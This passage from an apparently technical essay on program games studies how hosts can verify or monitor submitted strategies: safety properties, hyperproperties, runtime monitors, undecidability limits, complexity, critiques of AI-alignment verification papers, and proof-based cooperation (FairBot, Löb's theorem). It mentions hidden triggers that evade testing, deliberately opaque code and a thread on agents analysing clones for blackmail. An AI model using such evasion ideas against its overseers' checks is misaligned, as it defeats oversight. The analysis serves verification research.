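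A program can also satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, a program that hangs in the first round never defects first, unless the rules count a missing move as a defection. Hosts therefore often want both safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but there is a short elementary one. Let $\bar P$ be the set of executions whose every finite prefix can be continued to an execution in $P$. This is a safety property, and it contains $P$. Let $L$ consist of $P$ together with everything outside $\bar P$. Then $\bar P \cap L = P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite history has a continuation in $L$. If some continuation is in $P$, it is also in $L$. If none is, every continuation lies outside $\bar P$ and is therefore in $L$.

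### Properties that compare runs

Suppose the host requires that a program's moves not depend on who the opponent is. In each match, the program receives the opponent's name and the moves so far. One submitted program always cooperates with a player called Ann and always defects against everyone else.

The program's match with Ann could have been played by a program that cooperates with everybody, and its match with Bob by one that defects against everybody. Both of those programs treat all opponents alike, so neither match on its own shows that this program treats Ann and Bob differently.

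No property of single executions can express the demand for impartiality. Suppose some set $P$ of executions did, so that a program is impartial exactly when all its runs are in $P$. The program that always cooperates and the program that always defects are both impartial, so $P$ would have to contain every run of both. But every run of the program that favours Ann is also a run of one of those two, so all its runs would be in $P$ and it would count as impartial too.

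Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express such demands as hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, and a program satisfies it if the set of all the program's executions is a member. Their main examples come from computer security and include noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe.

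A host can refute impartiality with two finite runs, in which the names differ, the opponents' moves are the same, and the program's moves are not. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty $k$-safety if $k$ finite runs are always enough to expose a violation. They prove that for any $k$-safety hyperproperty $\mathbf{K}$ there is an ordinary safety property $K$ such that, for every program $S$,

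$$S \models \mathbf{K} \iff S^k \models K$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies" and $S^k$ is $k$ copies of $S$ running side by side. For impartiality, one runs two copies with different names as input and the same moves from the opponent, and looks for an invariant of the pair. With Tit for Tat the invariant is that both copies have the same last move in memory, so they always choose the same next move. With the program that favours Ann, the attempt fails at the line that reads the name. If the program tosses coins, both copies need the same tosses, or the proof has to compare probabilities instead.

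Some properties can't be checked by comparing only two copies of a program. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and may output a share when it runs. An observer may need $k$ runs to detect a leak. If the system must not leak the secret for any $k$, no fixed number of copies is enough, and in 2009 they had no complete proof method for hyperproperties of that kind.

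Claims about averages across matches are even harder to refute. No number of bad matches can refute the claim that a program "scores at least 2 points a round on average over all its matches", because other matches could raise the average. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about a computer service's average response time.

Hyperproperties can also fail to carry over from a design to the program that implements it. For example, a design might allow either move in each round. The possible moves are the same for every opponent, so the design is impartial in that sense. The program that favours Ann makes only moves that the design allows, but it isn't impartial. This can't happen with properties of single executions, because a program that drops some of the permitted behaviours can't add a bad one. Clarkson and Schneider show that it can't happen with $k$-safety either. A host should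 therefore prefer the two-run version of impartiality to the version based on possible moves.

The specification must also define which differences between opponents the program has to ignore. In a program game, the opponent's source code can reveal who wrote it, even if the host hides the name. CliqueBot, for instance, violates the requirement to treat opponents the same when their source code differs only in comments.

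Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, introduced a formal language called HyperLTL for demands like these. Its statements can begin with "for every run and every other run", whereas the older logic it extends describes one run at a time. HyperLTL can therefore express impartiality for a deterministic program as the requirement that, in any two runs, the program makes the same moves up to and including the first round in which the opponents' moves differ. The researchers also built a prototype that automatically checks statements in part of the language.

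### Every opponent, and every program one might have submitted

A claim about all opponents needs no new kind of proof, because a program's executions include its matches against every possible opponent. The bound on Tit for Tat's losses is therefore an ordinary safety property, and so is a payoff floor, which guarantees a minimum score against any opponent. A proof with nearly the same four cases shows that Tit for Tat scores at least $n-1$ points in $n$ rounds.

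"Is a best response" covers a different set of programs. Write $u(p, q)$ for the score of program $p$ against program $q$. Then $p$ is a best response to $q$ if

$$\forall p':\ u(p', q) \le u(p, q).$$

Here the opponent $q$ is fixed. If $p$ scores $v$ against $q$, the claim is that no program $p'$ the submitter could have handed in instead scores more than $v$ against $q$. This is a fact about $q$, so nobody can settle it by reading $p$ alone. The argument for CliqueBot was of this kind, because CliqueBot's code limits every program whose text differs from its own to 1 point.

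A program can have a good payoff floor without being a best response. In a match of exactly ten rounds, Tit for Tat scores 30 against itself, but a program that cooperates nine times and then defects scores 32. Things change if the players don't know when the match will end. Suppose that after each round the match continues with probability $\delta$. Tit for Tat is always in one of two states, about to cooperate or about to defect, and the future looks the same whenever it is in the same state. Some best reply therefore makes one fixed choice in each state, which leaves only three plans to compare:

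| Plan against Tit for Tat | Expected total | $\delta = 1/2$ | $\delta = 2/3$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $3/(1-\delta)$ | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$ | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | $5/(1-\delta^2)$ | 6.67 | 9 | 26.3 |

Tit for Tat always cooperates against itself, so it is a best response to itself exactly when $\delta$ is at least 2/3. Comparing the three plans covers all programs because Tit for Tat reacts only to moves. If the opponent reads source code, it can treat every program differently, so comparing the three plans no longer covers all programs.

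*Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms* (Pauly, 2018) presents a method for proving statements about equilibria under the rules of auctions, votes and negotiations. It extends Hoare logic, which proves statements of the form $\{P\}\,\pi\,\{Q\}$, which means that if program $\pi$ starts in a state satisfying $P$ and finishes, it ends in a state satisfying $Q$. In Pauly's version, players make choices while $\pi$ runs, and the statement is about whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a certain payoff exists. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is still an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Pauly proves that the method can derive only true statements of this form, and that it can derive all of them if $P$ and $Q$ may be arbitrary sets.

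The code for Pauly's auctions can't refer to the players' preferences, so whoever writes the proof has to supply them separately. A proof that a program is a best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma likewise assumes the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and it means little if the submitter cares about something else.

### Beliefs and intentions

If programs can send each other messages, a host may want a program that "doesn't mean to deceive". Researchers faced the problem of stating such a property in the 1990s, while designing common languages for software agents from different makers. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) defined its messages partly by the sender's state of mind. An agent that sent an "inform" message complied with the standard only if it believed the content.

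Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked when an independent observer could determine whether an agent complies with a language's semantics, and restated the argument in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999). A condition on the sender is a specification, so checking compliance is a problem of program verification. Verification requires knowing what it means for a program to meet the condition. The semantics of the programming language defines this for a condition such as "the variable x is greater than 6". But nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of belief to a program, so for "believes that x is greater than 6" there was no definite property to prove, regardless of computing power.

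A variable named `intends_to_cooperate` doesn't show that a program intends to cooperate, since the rest of the program may ignore it. The author's intentions may also differ from what the program does. The agent that planned a decoy function for the Coin Game meant to deceive, but its finished program had no decoy.

Wooldridge's remedy is to define the mental words in terms of the program's states. He borrows a definition of knowledge from the theory of distributed systems. A program knows a statement if the statement is true in every state of the whole system where the program's memory and position in its code are the same as now. In his example, a program sets its variable x to 5, counts upwards, and sends the message "x > 6" only after x has reached 7. The program knows the value of x in this sense, so the message complies.

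In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that sends "I will cooperate next round" follows the rule if its current state guarantees that it will cooperate. One can prove this for a program whose state fixes its next move, but the proof doesn't quite establish sincerity. Anything a program knows in this sense is true, because the actual state is one of the states that the definition covers. A false message therefore breaks the rule whether its author lied or made a mistake, and a program can mislead without breaking the rule by sending only well-chosen truths.

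Some programming languages for agents store beliefs and intentions explicitly, so "belief" and "intention" can be defined more closely to their ordinary meanings. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) tested whether agents in one such language use messages correctly by model checking, which automatically examines every state that a finite system can reach. Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2011) defined the meaning of messages in terms of how a particular agent language works. Both approaches rely on a specific agent language, so neither helps with an arbitrary Python program.

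In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh proposes defining messages by the public commitments they create, rather than by mental states alone. He argues that even someone who knows exactly how an agent works can't uniquely determine its beliefs and intentions, so publishing its source code doesn't solve the problem. In an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder had in mind. Similarly, an "inform" message commits the sender to the truth of its content, and a promise commits the sender to bringing something about. Singh also includes a commitment to be sincere, but he grants that agents in an open system can't safely tell whether another agent is sincere.

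If a program sends "I will cooperate next round" and then defects, the record of messages and moves shows the breach. Because the promise has a deadline, never breaking such a promise is a safety property, which can be proved with an invariant. Singh's formal definition requires only that a promise's content come true at some point in the future, so a program could promise cooperation, defect for a thousand rounds and still not be in breach.

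Commitments seem better for a host to specify. In this example they lead to almost the same requirement as Wooldridge's definition, and nobody has to agree on what a program knows. They don't rule out deception through true messages or silence, so a host who worries about those has to write further rules about what programs may send and when.

### What a monitor can enforce without a proof

A host can sometimes enforce a property without proving anything about the submitted program. It runs the program under a monitor, which inspects each action before it takes effect and steps in if the action would break the rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the policies that such monitors can enforce and introduced security automata, simple machines that specify them. According to the summary by Basin and colleagues (2012), such monitors can enforce only safety properties.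 A monitor has access only to what has happened so far in one run. It can't compare that run with others, and a program's failure to do something so far doesn't justify stopping it, because the program might still do it later.

The automaton for "never defects first" has two states. The first blocks any defection by the program. The second starts in the round after the opponent's first defection and allows any move. The automaton works on any program, including one that the host can't read.

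Schneider's monitors stop a program that is about to break the rule. If the game counts a missing move as a defection, stopping a program that is about to defect still results in a defection, so the monitor has to replace the move with cooperation. Monitors that can insert and suppress actions can also enforce some properties beyond safety.

Basin and colleagues also distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the opponent's moves, so it can't intervene once the opponent has defected against a cooperating program. To guarantee that a program never trails by more than 5 points, the monitor has to force it to defect whenever the opponent is ahead. The opponent's lead can't rise in a round in which the program defects, and it rises by at most 5 when the program cooperates, so it never exceeds 5. This gives any submitted program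 Tit for Tat's guarantee, though the host still needs a short proof about the monitor.

The opponent has to know about the monitor as well, because a player who has read only the program's source will expect different moves.

| Form | Example | What a proof needs | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Contains no network call | A search of the text | No need; the host checks before the match |
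| Safety | Never defects first | An invariant | Yes |
| Liveness | Always returns to cooperation in the end | A quantity that can't fall forever | Not in general; a version with a deadline, yes |
| Comparison of runs | Moves don't depend on the opponent's identity | An invariant of two copies side by side | No, though the host can withhold the identity |
| All opponents | Never trails by more than 5 points | An invariant that holds whatever the opponent plays | Yes, if it acts a round early |
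| Best response | Tit for Tat against itself, with $\delta \ge 2/3$ | A limit on what any program can score against the opponent | No |
| Belief or intention | Doesn't mean to deceive | A definition in terms of program states | No |
| Public commitment | Cooperates in the round after promising to | An invariant | Yes |

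## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

Every proof so far began with someone reading a particular program and finding out why it works. A host with hundreds of submissions would rather have an automatic checker that correctly determines, for any two programs, whether the first cooperates with the second. No such checker can exist, and the proof needs only a four-line program. People who write about AI safety disagree about how much else this rules out.

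### A program that contradicts its checker

Suppose someone has written the checker as a function, `cooperates(p, q)`. It returns `True` if program `p` cooperates after reading the source of `q`, and `False` if `p` defects or never returns a move. Anyone can then write a program called Contrarian by copying the checker's code into a file and adding these lines.

```python
def move(own_source, opponent_source):
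    if cooperates(own_source, opponent_source):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Contrarian defects if the checker returns `True` for it and cooperates if the checker returns `False`, so the checker is wrong either way, whoever the opponent is.

This argument depends on four assumptions. The checker must handle all programs, including Contrarian. It must always give an answer, because if it ran forever on Contrarian, Contrarian would never move and would have no answer to contradict. Its answers must always be correct. Programs must have no time limit, so that Contrarian can run the whole checker before it moves.

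Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program $x$ computes in a numbered list of all programs. This function may be partial, with no value on inputs where the program never finishes. Let $P$ be any set of computable partial functions that contains at least one of them but not all. Then no algorithm can decide, for every $x$, whether $\varphi_x \in P$.

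Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the theorem this way and derives it from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Contrarian's trick also proves it. Given a function $f$ in $P$ and a function $g$ outside it, one can write a program that runs the supposed checker on its own source, then behaves like $g$ if the answer is yes and like $f$ if the answer is no.

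Rice's theorem covers only questions about what a program computes, not questions about its text. A checker can easily decide whether a program has at most 100 lines, or whether CliqueBot will cooperate with it, since both depend only on the program's text. Whether a program cooperates with its own copy also depends partly on its text, because it reads the copy's text. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to that question, but no checker can answer it for every program, because Contrarian can play its own copy.

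### Giving up one assumption at a time

If the host lets the checker reject some cooperative programs, the checker is still sound and still always answers, but `False` now only means "not accepted". If the checker accepted Contrarian, Contrarian would defect, so a sound checker must reject it, and Contrarian then cooperates. Every sound checker that always answers therefore rejects at least one cooperative program. The host can add that program to a list of exceptions, but a new Contrarian can be written against the amended checker. How many *useful* programs a checker rejects depends on its design.

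A host who doesn't need a guaranteed answer can simply run `p` against `q` and wait. This method never gives a wrong answer and recognises every cooperating program, because cooperation in one match shows up after a finite time, but it waits forever if `p` hangs. For the property "never defects first, against any opponent", a search through all possible histories will eventually find any violation, but it runs forever on a program that has the property.

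That second question stays undecidable even if every program returns a move in every round. For example, a program might defect in round $n$ if it finds positive whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $k$, none above $n$ and with $k$ at least 3, such that $a^k + b^k = c^k$, and cooperate otherwise. Each search is finite, so the program always returns a move. It never defects, but proving this requires proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which went unproved for more than 350 years. If the program instead simulates the first $n$ steps of some other machine in round $n$ and defects once that machine has halted, it never defects exactly when the machine never halts. A checker that settled every such case would therefore solve the halting problem.

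The same reasoning limits proofs. A computer can list all the proofs in a formal system one by one, so it can find every program that the system proves compliant. If a sound system could prove this for every compliant program, a host could run that search alongside the search for violations, and one of the two would always finish. Since that is impossible, every sound system leaves some compliant programs unproved. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. (Löb's theorem, a close relative, matters when programs look for proofs about each other.)

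If a verifier is allowed to be wrong sometimes, it can rely on testing. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) classes all current methods of evaluating AI alignment as testing of this kind, including benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Standard statistics can bound the chance of passing a bad system, but only if the test inputs resemble the real ones. An opponent who knows a program's hidden trigger will make sure the real inputs differ from those tested.

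The host can also restrict the language. Coq, and Idris with its totality check switched on, accept only programs whose form guarantees that they halt, so running `p` against `q` always settles a single match. Contrarian can't be written in such a language, because it would have to contain an interpreter for that language, and no language in which every program halts can express its own interpreter. But the Fermat program can be written in one, so claims about all rounds or all opponents remain undecidable. They become decidable if the host allows only programs with a fixed, finite amount of memory.

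If the submitter supplies a proof, the host only has to check it, which is the idea behind proof-carrying code. Checking takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length. That length can be a problem because no formula can compute, from a program's size, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a formula, the host could decide whether any program cooperates by trying every proof up to that limit. Some short cooperative programs therefore have only extremely long proofs.

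A time limit makes the property decidable, because the host can check whether a program cooperates with `q` within $T$ steps by running it for $T$ steps. No general method can be much faster. If a checker always answered within $T/2$ steps, a Contrarian that uses it would finish in $T/2$ steps plus a few more, within the limit, and would contradict it as before. So for some programs, the checker must run for roughly as long as the program is allowed to. Writing "$T = 10^{18}$" takes only a few characters, so even a very short program can take a very long time to check. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it applies to the worst programs. Simpler ones, such as Tit for Tat, can be understood without running them for $10^{18}$ rounds.

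### Two small machines

Many strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma need very little memory. A finite-state strategy is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. If one player has $m$ states and the other has $n$, there are at most $mn$ pairs of states. Each pair determines the next, so the match repeats forever once a pair recurs, which happens by round $mn + 1$ at the latest.

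Alternator, for example, has two states, A and B. It cooperates in A, defects in B, and switches after every round. Its opponent, Two Strikes, has three states that count Alternator's defections. It cooperates while the count is 0 or 1 and defects forever once the count reaches 2.

| Round | States | Moves (Alternator, Two Strikes) | Points | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
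| 2 | B, 0 | D, C | 5, 0 | 8, 3 |
| 3 | A, 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | 11, 6 |
| 4 | B, 1 | D, C | 5, 0 | 16, 6 |
| 5 | A, 2 | C, D | 0, 5 | 16, 11 |
| 6 | B, 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 17, 12 |
| 7 | A, 2 | C, D | 0, 5 | 17, 17 |

The states in round 7 are the same as in round 5, so rounds 5 and 6 repeat forever. In the long run Alternator averages exactly (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 points a round and Two Strikes averages exactly (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The match passes through all six possible pairs before any of them recurs, so the bound of $mn$ can't be lowered in general. A host who watched only the first four rounds would have seen Alternator winning 16 to 6.

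Claims about every opponent are just as easy to check here. To check whether a finite-state strategy ever defects first, one traces its states from the start, assuming the opponent always cooperates. The path must loop within $m$ steps. Two Strikes passes because it stays at 0 and cooperates. Alternator fails because it moves to B and defects.

We can also work out how well the best possible opponent does against Two Strikes. The count of strikes never goes down, so it eventually stays at 0, 1 or 2. If it stays at 0 or 1, the opponent cooperates from then on and gets 3 points a round. If it reaches 2, the opponent gets at most 1 point a round from then on. So no opponent can average more than 3 points a round in the long run. An opponent can still gain 2 extra points by defecting once and then cooperating, so Two Strikes is not a best response to itself in a long match of unknown length.

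### What larger programs cost to check

The method above is fast only when someone has listed the states. A program with $s$ bits of memory can have $2^s$ states, so two programs with 50 bits each can have $2^{100}$ pairs of states, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. At a billion rounds a second, checking them all would take 40 trillion years.

Even a match of fixed length can be hard to analyse. Suppose a program cooperates for $n$ rounds and treats the opponent's moves as the values of $n$ logical variables, with C for true and D for false. In the next round it defects if those values satisfy a certain formula. The program with the 20-move trigger is an example, and only one list of values satisfies its formula.

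Deciding whether any opponent can trigger the defection is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the standard example of an NP-complete problem. For problems in the class NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a list of moves that triggers the defection. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Establishing that *no* opponent can trigger the defection is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Agarwal cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that checking simple properties of a standard kind of neural network is also NP-complete, even over a bounded range of inputs.

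If the match can go on indefinitely and each program has $s$ bits of memory, deciding whether the match ever reaches a defection is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Here the computer can simulate the match, storing only the current pair of states and a step counter, and stop after as many steps as there are possible pairs. PSPACE contains NP, and researchers believe that it is larger.

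None of these labels specifies a running time. Even if no fast algorithm for NP-complete problems exists, the best one might take about $n^{\log n}$ steps, which grows far more slowly than $2^n$. To derive exponential lower bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT restricted to three-variable clauses) needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case on formulas with $n$ variables.

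In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic released a proof of its own. For formulas with $m$ clauses of any fixed size, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

A Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". Other researchers soon posted simpler versions, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. Three theorists are coordinating an independent examination, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* cautions that taking part in the examination does not certify the proof.

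It is sensible to set aside any claim about how long verification takes that depends on ETH. That doesn't make verification fast. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent in the algorithm's running time for a million variables is about $0.97n$, hardly better than trying every combination. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems in general, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms is still open.

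### What follows for reading other programs

The thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* begins with a post about thought experiments in which one AI reads another's source code to work out how it makes decisions. The post argues that, by Rice's theorem, no program can do this reliably for arbitrary programs. It asks whether this means an agent could never use such an analysis to blackmail another agent, even its own clone.

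The replies point out that the theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving things about specific programs. A program that only returns 0 provably halts, and people routinely write such proofs in languages like Coq and Idris. Another reply objects that the argument would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. These replies seem right, and the clone case is even simpler, since an agent can recognise its clone the way CliqueBot does, without any analysis.

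The post is right that a mathematician can pick programs that are easy to reason about, but a host gets whatever people send, and some of them may make their code opaque on purpose. The host can refuse any program it can't verify. That works if submitters want to be accepted and are able to write programs the host can verify, and neither condition is a question of computability.

### The claimed trilemma

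Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means running in time polynomial in the size of the system. A procedure can have any two of these properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Faster methods are sound but certify only a limited range of inputs. Scoring systems by a proxy, such as a learned reward, is fast and can pass every good system, but it also passes bad ones.

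Part of the argument relies on the hardness results above and holds if NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, as is usually assumed. For architectures that can run any program, Agarwal instead uses Rice's theorem, but notes that today's language models are not strictly of this kind because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

In the other half of the trilemma, Agarwal claims that a sound and fast procedure can't be complete, because it can query the system on only finitely many inputs. This applies to black-box testing but not to a host who has the source code. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 on inputs above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 below it, and counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who never tries one of those inputs can't tell them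 apart. But Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself, and a checker that receives $\theta$ can compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and very fast.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a small neural network, with 32 hidden units, that was meant to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A fast and sound method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. Agarwal takes this as a loss of completeness, but the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square. If it does, the method was right not to certify the whole square.

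### Claims about finite and self-modifying systems

Gumbau Mezquita argues that even restricting AI to finite machines doesn't help. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can certify any single finite system, but cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The paper concludes that a certificate obtained in a bounded setting can never be universal. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all statements, and a host usually has one statement to establish. The four-case proof about Tit for Tat, for example, covers matches of every finite length.

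The paper also claims that some properties of fixed finite systems take at least exponential time to verify, assuming that not all PSPACE problems have fast algorithms. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) similarly infers exponential time from coNP-completeness. Both inferences need stronger assumptions than the ones given. The refutation of ETH, if it holds up, illustrates this by giving an NP-complete problem an algorithm that beats every $2^{cn}$ without showing that fast algorithms exist.

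Yao's other main claim is that safe policies make up a vanishingly small share of all possible policies. This may well be true, but it matters little to a host, because people don't write programs by picking them at random. A deterministic strategy for 200 rounds, chosen at random, has a 1 in $2^{200}$ chance of never defecting first, because it must cooperate in all 200 rounds against a steady cooperator. Yet Tit for Tat, which never defects first, takes only two lines to write.

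Programs that rewrite themselves raise a harder problem. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. The paper wrongly infers from this that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next rewrite. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it returns an answer on every input, and the rewrite makes it answer on input 0 at most. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so the correct prediction for a program known to be safe is always "no". The only undecidable question here is whether the program was safe before the rewrite.

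The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it cooperates with Ann, and the rewrite makes it treat Ann as it used to treat Bob. Knowing that the program cooperates with Ann now doesn't help predict whether its successor will.

But the paper's broader conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, is too strong. A program could punish each defection with one round of defection and, after every match, rewrite itself to punish for one round longer. It would never stop changing what it computes, but a short induction shows that no version defects first.

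### What refusing unproved programs costs

Even if nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, it is still an open question whether the programs people want have versions that a sound checker accepts. For a property like "never defects first", they always do. An agent can wrap any program that has the property, whether or not anyone can prove it, in the monitor that turns a first defection into cooperation. The wrapped program makes the same moves as the original, and the proof only has to cover the monitor's few lines. The Fermat program passes in this form without any number theory, and so does a neural network of any size. The host still rejects some compliant programs as written, but this doesn't exclude any compliant behaviour, because agents can submit the wrapped versions instead.

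When there is no deadline, a sound proof system cannot verify every program that always returns an answer, even if the programs may be rewritten. Suppose we list all the programs that the system proves will always return a number. We can then define a function that, for each $n$, runs the $n$th program on input $n$ and adds 1 to the result. This function always has a value, but it differs from the $n$th program on input $n$, so no program that computes it is on the list. A deadline removes the problem, because a wrapper can return a default answer when time runs out.

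## Programs that act on proofs about each other

A program can avoid CliqueBot's dependence on exact text by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate:

```python
def move(own_source, opponent_source):
    claim = "opponent_source returns C after reading own_source"
    if proof_search(k, claim, own_source, opponent_source):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Here `proof_search` tries every text of up to `k` characters and returns `True` if one of them is a valid proof of the claim in a fixed formal system. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program FairBot and mostly puts no limit on the length of the proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies the version with a limit and calls it DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). Duclaux and colleagues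 call it DupocBot.

The formal system is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or an extension of it. Logicians encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims like "this program cooperates with that one" or "this claim has a proof of at most $k$ characters".

### Why no opponent can exploit it

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the formal system is sound, the opponent does cooperate in that case, so DupocBot never cooperates with a defector and always scores at least 1, against any opponent and for any $k$.

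Against DefectBot, which always defects, the claim that the opponent cooperates is false and has no proof of any length, so DupocBot defects and both players get 1. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, the claim is true and easy to prove, so DupocBot cooperates and both get 3 if $k$ is large enough to allow the proof.

An opponent can earn 5 only by defecting against a cooperator, and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So if two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

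### What two copies do

Two copies do cooperate, but this isn't obvious. Each one cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. It seems that such a proof would have to contain a proof that the other copy finds a proof, and so on forever, which is impossible in a finite text. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the programs would defect.

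In fact they cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this for unlimited proofs, in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\vdash \varphi$ for "the system proves $\varphi$", and $\Box\varphi$ for the sentence, in the system's own language, that $\varphi$ has a proof. Löb's theorem states:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } \vdash \varphi.$$

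By Löb's theorem, a system can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only for statements $\varphi$ that it can already prove. This holds even if the system is sound, in which case $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ is true for every $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is a contradiction, $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

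Let $\varphi$ be "the two copies cooperate". If $\varphi$ has a proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, so $\varphi$ is true. This argument uses only the programs' code, so we can formalize it in the system, which gives $\vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$. By Löb's theorem the system proves $\varphi$, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods provide a sentence $\Psi$ that is provably equivalent to "if $\Psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". The system then proves each of these lines:

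1. $\Psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\Psi \to \varphi)$, by the choice of $\Psi$.
2. $\Box\Psi \to \Box(\Box\Psi \to \varphi)$, because a proof of $\Psi$ can be extended to a proof of anything provably equivalent to it.
3. $\Box\Psi \to \Box\Box\Psi$, because the system can check a proof and thereby prove that it exists.
4. $\Box\Psi \to \Box\varphi$, by joining the proofs from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\Box\Psi \to \varphi$, from line 4 and the assumption $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.
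6. $\Psi$, because line 5 is equivalent to it by line 1.
7. $\Box\Psi$, because lines 1 to 6 are a proof of $\Psi$.
8. $\varphi$, from lines 5 and 7.

Two FairBots don't have to be identical to cooperate, and can even be written in different programming languages. Let $A$ be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and $B$ be "program 2 cooperates with program 1". The code of the two programs gives $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$. A proof of $A \wedge B$ yields a proof of each half, so $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$. Löb's theorem then gives $A \wedge B$, which means both programs cooperate.

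### The generous program that defects against itself

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent will defect. Because the proof system is sound, the opponent also defects whenever CupodBot does, so CupodBot never exploits anyone.

Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when $k$ is large, even though CupodBot looks more cooperative than DupocBot. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The theorem leads two copies of either bot to make whichever move a proof triggers, which is cooperation for DupocBot and defection for CupodBot.

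Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could follow the same pattern. If two institutions cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well, and each would defect once it could confidently predict the other's defection, greater openness could lead both to defect in a self-fulfilling prophecy. They recommend that institutions consider adopting rules more like DupocBot's before revealing how they work. The argument assumes that rules determine an institution's decisions roughly as code determines a program's actions, which is doubtful for most institutions.

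The results also hold for some programs that act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability $q$. For large $k$, two copies both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$, or $q^2$ if their random choices are independent. When $q$ is 0.95, the probability that both cooperate is at least 90%.

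### Why the budget has to be large

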